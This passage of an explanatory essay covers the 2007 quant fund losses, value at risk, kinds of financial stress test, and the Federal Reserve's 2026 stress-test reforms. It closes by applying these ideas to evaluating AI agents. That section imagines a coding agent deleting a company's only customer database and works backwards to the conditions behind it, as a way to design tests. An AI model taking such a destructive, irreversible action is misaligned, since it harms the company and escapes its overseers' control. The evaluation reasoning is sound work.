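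| Day | Return without borrowing | Return with leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund with leverage of 8 would have lost 5.5% if it had kept its positions all week, and about 24% if it had sold everything on Thursday evening. Press reports put real funds' losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%, and many funds had cut their positions before Friday's rebound.

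Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its shares quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold too. The rebound supports this explanation, because prices would probably have stayed at their new levels if investors had learned something new about the companies. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in the market cannot have caused the first losses.

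The evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative. Khandani and Lo (2011), a follow-up with the same title, uses transactions data to trace the selling to a short burst on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6. Cliff Asness, whose firm AQR was among those hit, also blamed forced selling. Time quotes him citing the size of the moves as evidence.

### Value at risk

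Banks and funds often summarise their risk in one number. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small chosen probability over a chosen period. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average near zero, the one-day VaR at 99% is

VaR = 2.33 × σ × V

where V is the portfolio's value and σ is the standard deviation of its daily returns.

Suppose a fund has $10 million in each of ten positions. Each position's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, and the correlation between any two positions is 0.1. Because the positions partly offset one another, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is only

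2% × √(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.87%

The VaR is then 2.33 × 0.87% × $100 million, or about $2.0 million. The fund should lose more than that on two or three trading days a year.

In a crisis, correlations tend to rise, because frightened or indebted investors sell many things at once. If the correlation in the example rises to 0.8, the portfolio's standard deviation becomes 1.81% and its VaR becomes $4.2 million, even though no single position has become riskier. A VaR calculated from calm years would not reflect this increase.

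VaR also doesn't measure how large losses are beyond the threshold. A fund that sells insurance against a market crash might earn $150,000 on 99.5% of days and lose $20 million on the other 0.5%. It loses money on fewer than 1% of days, so its VaR at 99% shows no loss. A better measure for this fund is expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 1% of days, which is about $9.9 million.

Both measures can be badly off if the assumed distribution is wrong. Khandani and Lo quote David Viniar, then finance chief of the bank Goldman Sachs, on the events of August 2007: "We were seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves". Under a normal distribution, the probability of a loss that large on any one day is about 3 in 10¹³⁸, and Viniar said it had happened several days in a row. A wrong model is a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

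### Four kinds of financial stress test

In a stress test, an analyst chooses a bad situation and works out the loss it would cause, without estimating how likely the situation is. For example, a bank might have $50 billion in long-term bonds, $50 billion in loans and $8 billion of capital. Each one-point rise in interest rates lowers the value of the bonds by about 6%, or $3 billion. Each 1% of the loans that borrowers fail to repay costs the bank $0.5 billion. If rates rise by r points and borrowers fail to repay L% of the loans, the bank's loss in billions of dollars is 3r + 0.5L.

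| Kind of test | Situation | Loss | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity test | Rates rise 1 point and nothing else changes | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Replayed crisis | As in a past recession, rates fall 1 point and 8% of loans are lost | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| Invented scenario | Rates rise 2 points and 4% of loans are lost | $8 billion | None |
| Reverse stress test | Any that uses up all the capital | $8 billion | None |

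A sensitivity test is easy to interpret but can miss dangerous combinations of changes. Testing one change at a time would also have missed the robot policies' failure, since they coped with either of two changes but not with both.

A stress test that replays a past crisis is hard to dismiss as far-fetched, but the next crisis may be different. On the day in 1998 when LTCM lost $550 million, Khandani and Lo's share strategy gained 1%. Its worst daily loss that August and September was 1.6%, and it gained 6.6% the next day. A fund that had tested the strategy by replaying LTCM's crisis would have had no warning of August 2007.

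Invented scenarios can include things that have never happened. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 forecasting models on 30 artificial markets, including some with sudden jumps and others that switched between regimes. Simple models often beat complex neural networks, and some models that did well in steady conditions became much worse when the regime switched. Because the researchers had generated the data, they knew which feature each model could not handle. This is harder to identify with real prices, where many such features occur together. But the artificial markets are much simpler than real ones, so the results do not show which model would make the most money.

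In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from failure and looks for its causes. For the bank in the table, that means solving 3r + 0.5L = 8. Either loan losses of 16% or a 2.7-point rise in rates would be enough to make the bank fail. Loan losses that large would be extraordinary, but long-term US rates rose by more than 2.7 points between late 2021 and late 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after higher rates reduced the value of its bonds and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

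### The Federal Reserve's tests of large banks

Supervisors began testing large US banks during the financial crisis that started in 2008, when investors did not know which banks could survive. In a 2025 speech, which InsuranceNewsNet reprinted as *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Fed governor Michael Barr described the first test, which assumed a further severe fall in house prices. Regulators estimated each bank's losses, worked out how much capital it needed to keep lending, and published each bank's results.

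The Fed still tests banks in much this way. According to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), the latest test covered 32 banks. In its scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

The results normally affect how much capital each bank must have. Regulators measure this as a ratio of capital to assets, with risky assets counting for more. *Smoothing the Stress Test*, a policy note from the Levy Economics Institute (2026), explains the calculation. On top of a fixed minimum, each bank needs a stress capital buffer of

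max(projected fall in the ratio + four quarters of dividends, 2.5%)

Suppose a bank's ratio falls by 2.8 points in the test and its dividends are worth 0.5 points. Its buffer is the sum, 3.3%. If the ratio falls by only 1.6 points, the sum is 2.1%, so the 2.5% floor applies. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the difference between the two buffers is $8 billion of capital.

The projected fall for the large banks was 2.8 points in 2024 and 1.6 points in 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the 2026 figure was the smallest since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020. The smaller fall did not lower any bank's buffer, because the Fed had voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it revised the tests. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, opposed keeping them because they would be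 out of date.

The Levy Economics Institute attributes the smaller fall to higher projected revenues, not lower losses, so it does not necessarily mean that banks are safer. High interest rates raise banks' income, and the Fed's scenario then assumes that rates fall in the recession, as in the replayed crisis in the table. The scenario leaves out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high and bonds lose value. The Fed has explored such a case separately, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, but those tests do not set the buffers.

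### Should banks see the test in advance?

The Fed's board voted 6–1 for new stress test rules on September 30, 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will ask for public comments on its scenarios and on major changes to its models every year. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two stress test results. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level, according to Bao (2026), in *Fed Passes Stress Test Reform by 6 Votes to 1*, an article in Chinese.

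The estimate of about half is consistent with simple arithmetic. Each year, the two-year average drops one old result and adds a new one, so it moves by half the difference between them. If a bank's results vary only by chance, the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging. But if the risk is growing, averaging delays the buffer's response. For example, if the projected fall went from 1.6 points one year to 3 points the next, the buffer would reflect a fall of only 2.3.

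Barr cast the only vote against the new rules. He had set out his objections a year earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). Banks that know the models can buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate, or hedge their positions just before the test. They are also likely to object to anything that raises their requirements and to keep quiet about errors in their favour. Barr added that the proposed scenario for 2026 was mild by past standards.

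He also calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. In its proposal, the Fed described changes to its revenue model as largely offsetting this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies partly on banks' own estimates, which they now have a reason to make more optimistic.

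Barr also warns of a "model monoculture". If banks manage their risks with the Fed's models instead of their own, they may crowd into the assets those models favour, a danger that recalls August 2007. The Fed's tests leave out contagion, the extra losses that large banks in trouble would cause one another. A test that gives every bank the same fixed set of prices can't show how prices would change if all the banks had to sell.

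Supporters of the new rules think a secret test is unfair and probably less accurate. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who complained of limited transparency, results that swing too much from year to year, and no meaningful way to appeal. Waller (2025) expects outside comments to improve the models. In response to the concern about gaming, the House Financial Services Committee argues that if banks could use a published model to get better results without reducing their risks, the real problem would be serious weaknesses in the model.

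That reply is correct, but every model has weaknesses. Publishing a model helps critics find them but also helps banks exploit them, so much depends on whether the Fed can fix them first. The new rules may put the Fed at a disadvantage, because it must consult the public before making a major change, while a bank can change its investments at once. But banks had no good way to challenge errors in the old models, and nobody has measured how much gaming the new rules will cause.

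Christopher Appel, a former Fed official whom Bao quotes, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it more flexibly to find weaknesses. This would reduce the reward for gaming, but the Fed would need another way to decide how much capital each bank must hold.

### Guidance on model risk

Banks also use thousands of their own models, for example to price loans or detect fraud. In April 2026, the Fed and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing these models. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the possible financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Even an accurate model can be risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose.

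The guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model throughout its life. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get the model changed. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, by checking its assumptions and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. It should then watch for changes in markets or customers that make the model less accurate, and consider further analysis before using the model for something new. The bank should also look at its models together, since several may depend on the same data or the same mistaken assumption.

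The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers traditional statistical models and some kinds of AI, but excludes AI agents and generative AI, including language models, which the regulators call too new and fast-changing. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

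### What AI evaluators can borrow

In *Standard Benchmarks Fail*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply ideas from risk engineering to language-model agents used in finance. They argue that average accuracy or profit can make an unsafe agent look reliable. They recommend stress-testing the model, the workflow around it and the wider system against problems such as invented facts, out-of-date data and malicious instructions. They audited six agents on three tasks and found weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks had missed.

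Their work concerns agents in finance. Extending the comparison to AI evaluation in general is an untested inference from how the two fields work, but several practices seem to carry over.

The simplest safeguard is to record every trial, because readers of an AI leaderboard, like investors, need to know how many were run. Developers could log each version and each test run before they see its score.

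The idea of effective challenge also helps in judging outside tests of AI models. A tester who can only publish criticism after a model's release may be knowledgeable and independent, but has little power to get the model changed.

Scenarios chosen for their severity would test for rare dangers that a random sample of tasks mostly leaves out. Suppose a company wants a coding agent to maintain its systems. Very few ordinary tasks give the agent a chance to delete the only copy of a customer database, so its average score provides almost no evidence about whether it would.

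A reverse test would start with the deleted database and work backwards. The agent must have had permission to delete it, the backups must have been missing or within the agent's reach, and the command must have run without review. Perhaps the instructions were also ambiguous. Testers can then build tasks that combine these conditions. The company may find that moving the backups out of reach is cheaper and more reliable than trying to train the agent never to make the mistake.

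Evaluators could also state limits on use. A good score on fixing bugs in Python projects would support using the agent for that work, but a company that wanted it to change payroll records would need new tests.

The risk of shared mistakes may be even greater in AI than in banking, because many products run on the same few models. Suppose five agents check each payment for fraud, and each misses 10% of frauds. If their errors are independent, all five will miss only about one fraud in 100,000. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, they could all miss one in ten.

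### Where the comparison breaks down

Signals are much weaker in finance than in AI evaluation, where 500 maths problems are plenty to distinguish a model that solves 80% of them from one that solves 70%.

AI evaluators can also make new data, such as GSM1k. They can repeat a task as often as the budget allows and change one condition at a time, whereas nobody can rerun 2008 to see how a strategy would have done if events had gone slightly differently.

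This advantage is smaller for rare failures. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 realistic trials with no such mistakes. For failures this rare, AI evaluators have the same problem as someone estimating the risk of a financial crisis from a few decades of prices.

Another difference is that traders compete for the same profits, so an edge tends to shrink as others learn of it. Arithmetic does not get harder when more models learn it, so evidence of a real skill should usually stay valid for longer than evidence of a trading edge. The exceptions are tasks with an opponent, such as catching spam, fraud or cyberattacks. Attackers learn to avoid the methods that caught them before, so past scores can go out of date as quickly as a trading strategy.

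Failure is easier to define in finance than in AI. Profits and losses are amounts of money, and people broadly agree on what a loss is, although accounting rules can hide one for a while. Evaluators who want to stress-test an AI model's harmlessness or reasoning first have to decide what counts as a failure, and if they get that wrong, a more severe scenario does not help.
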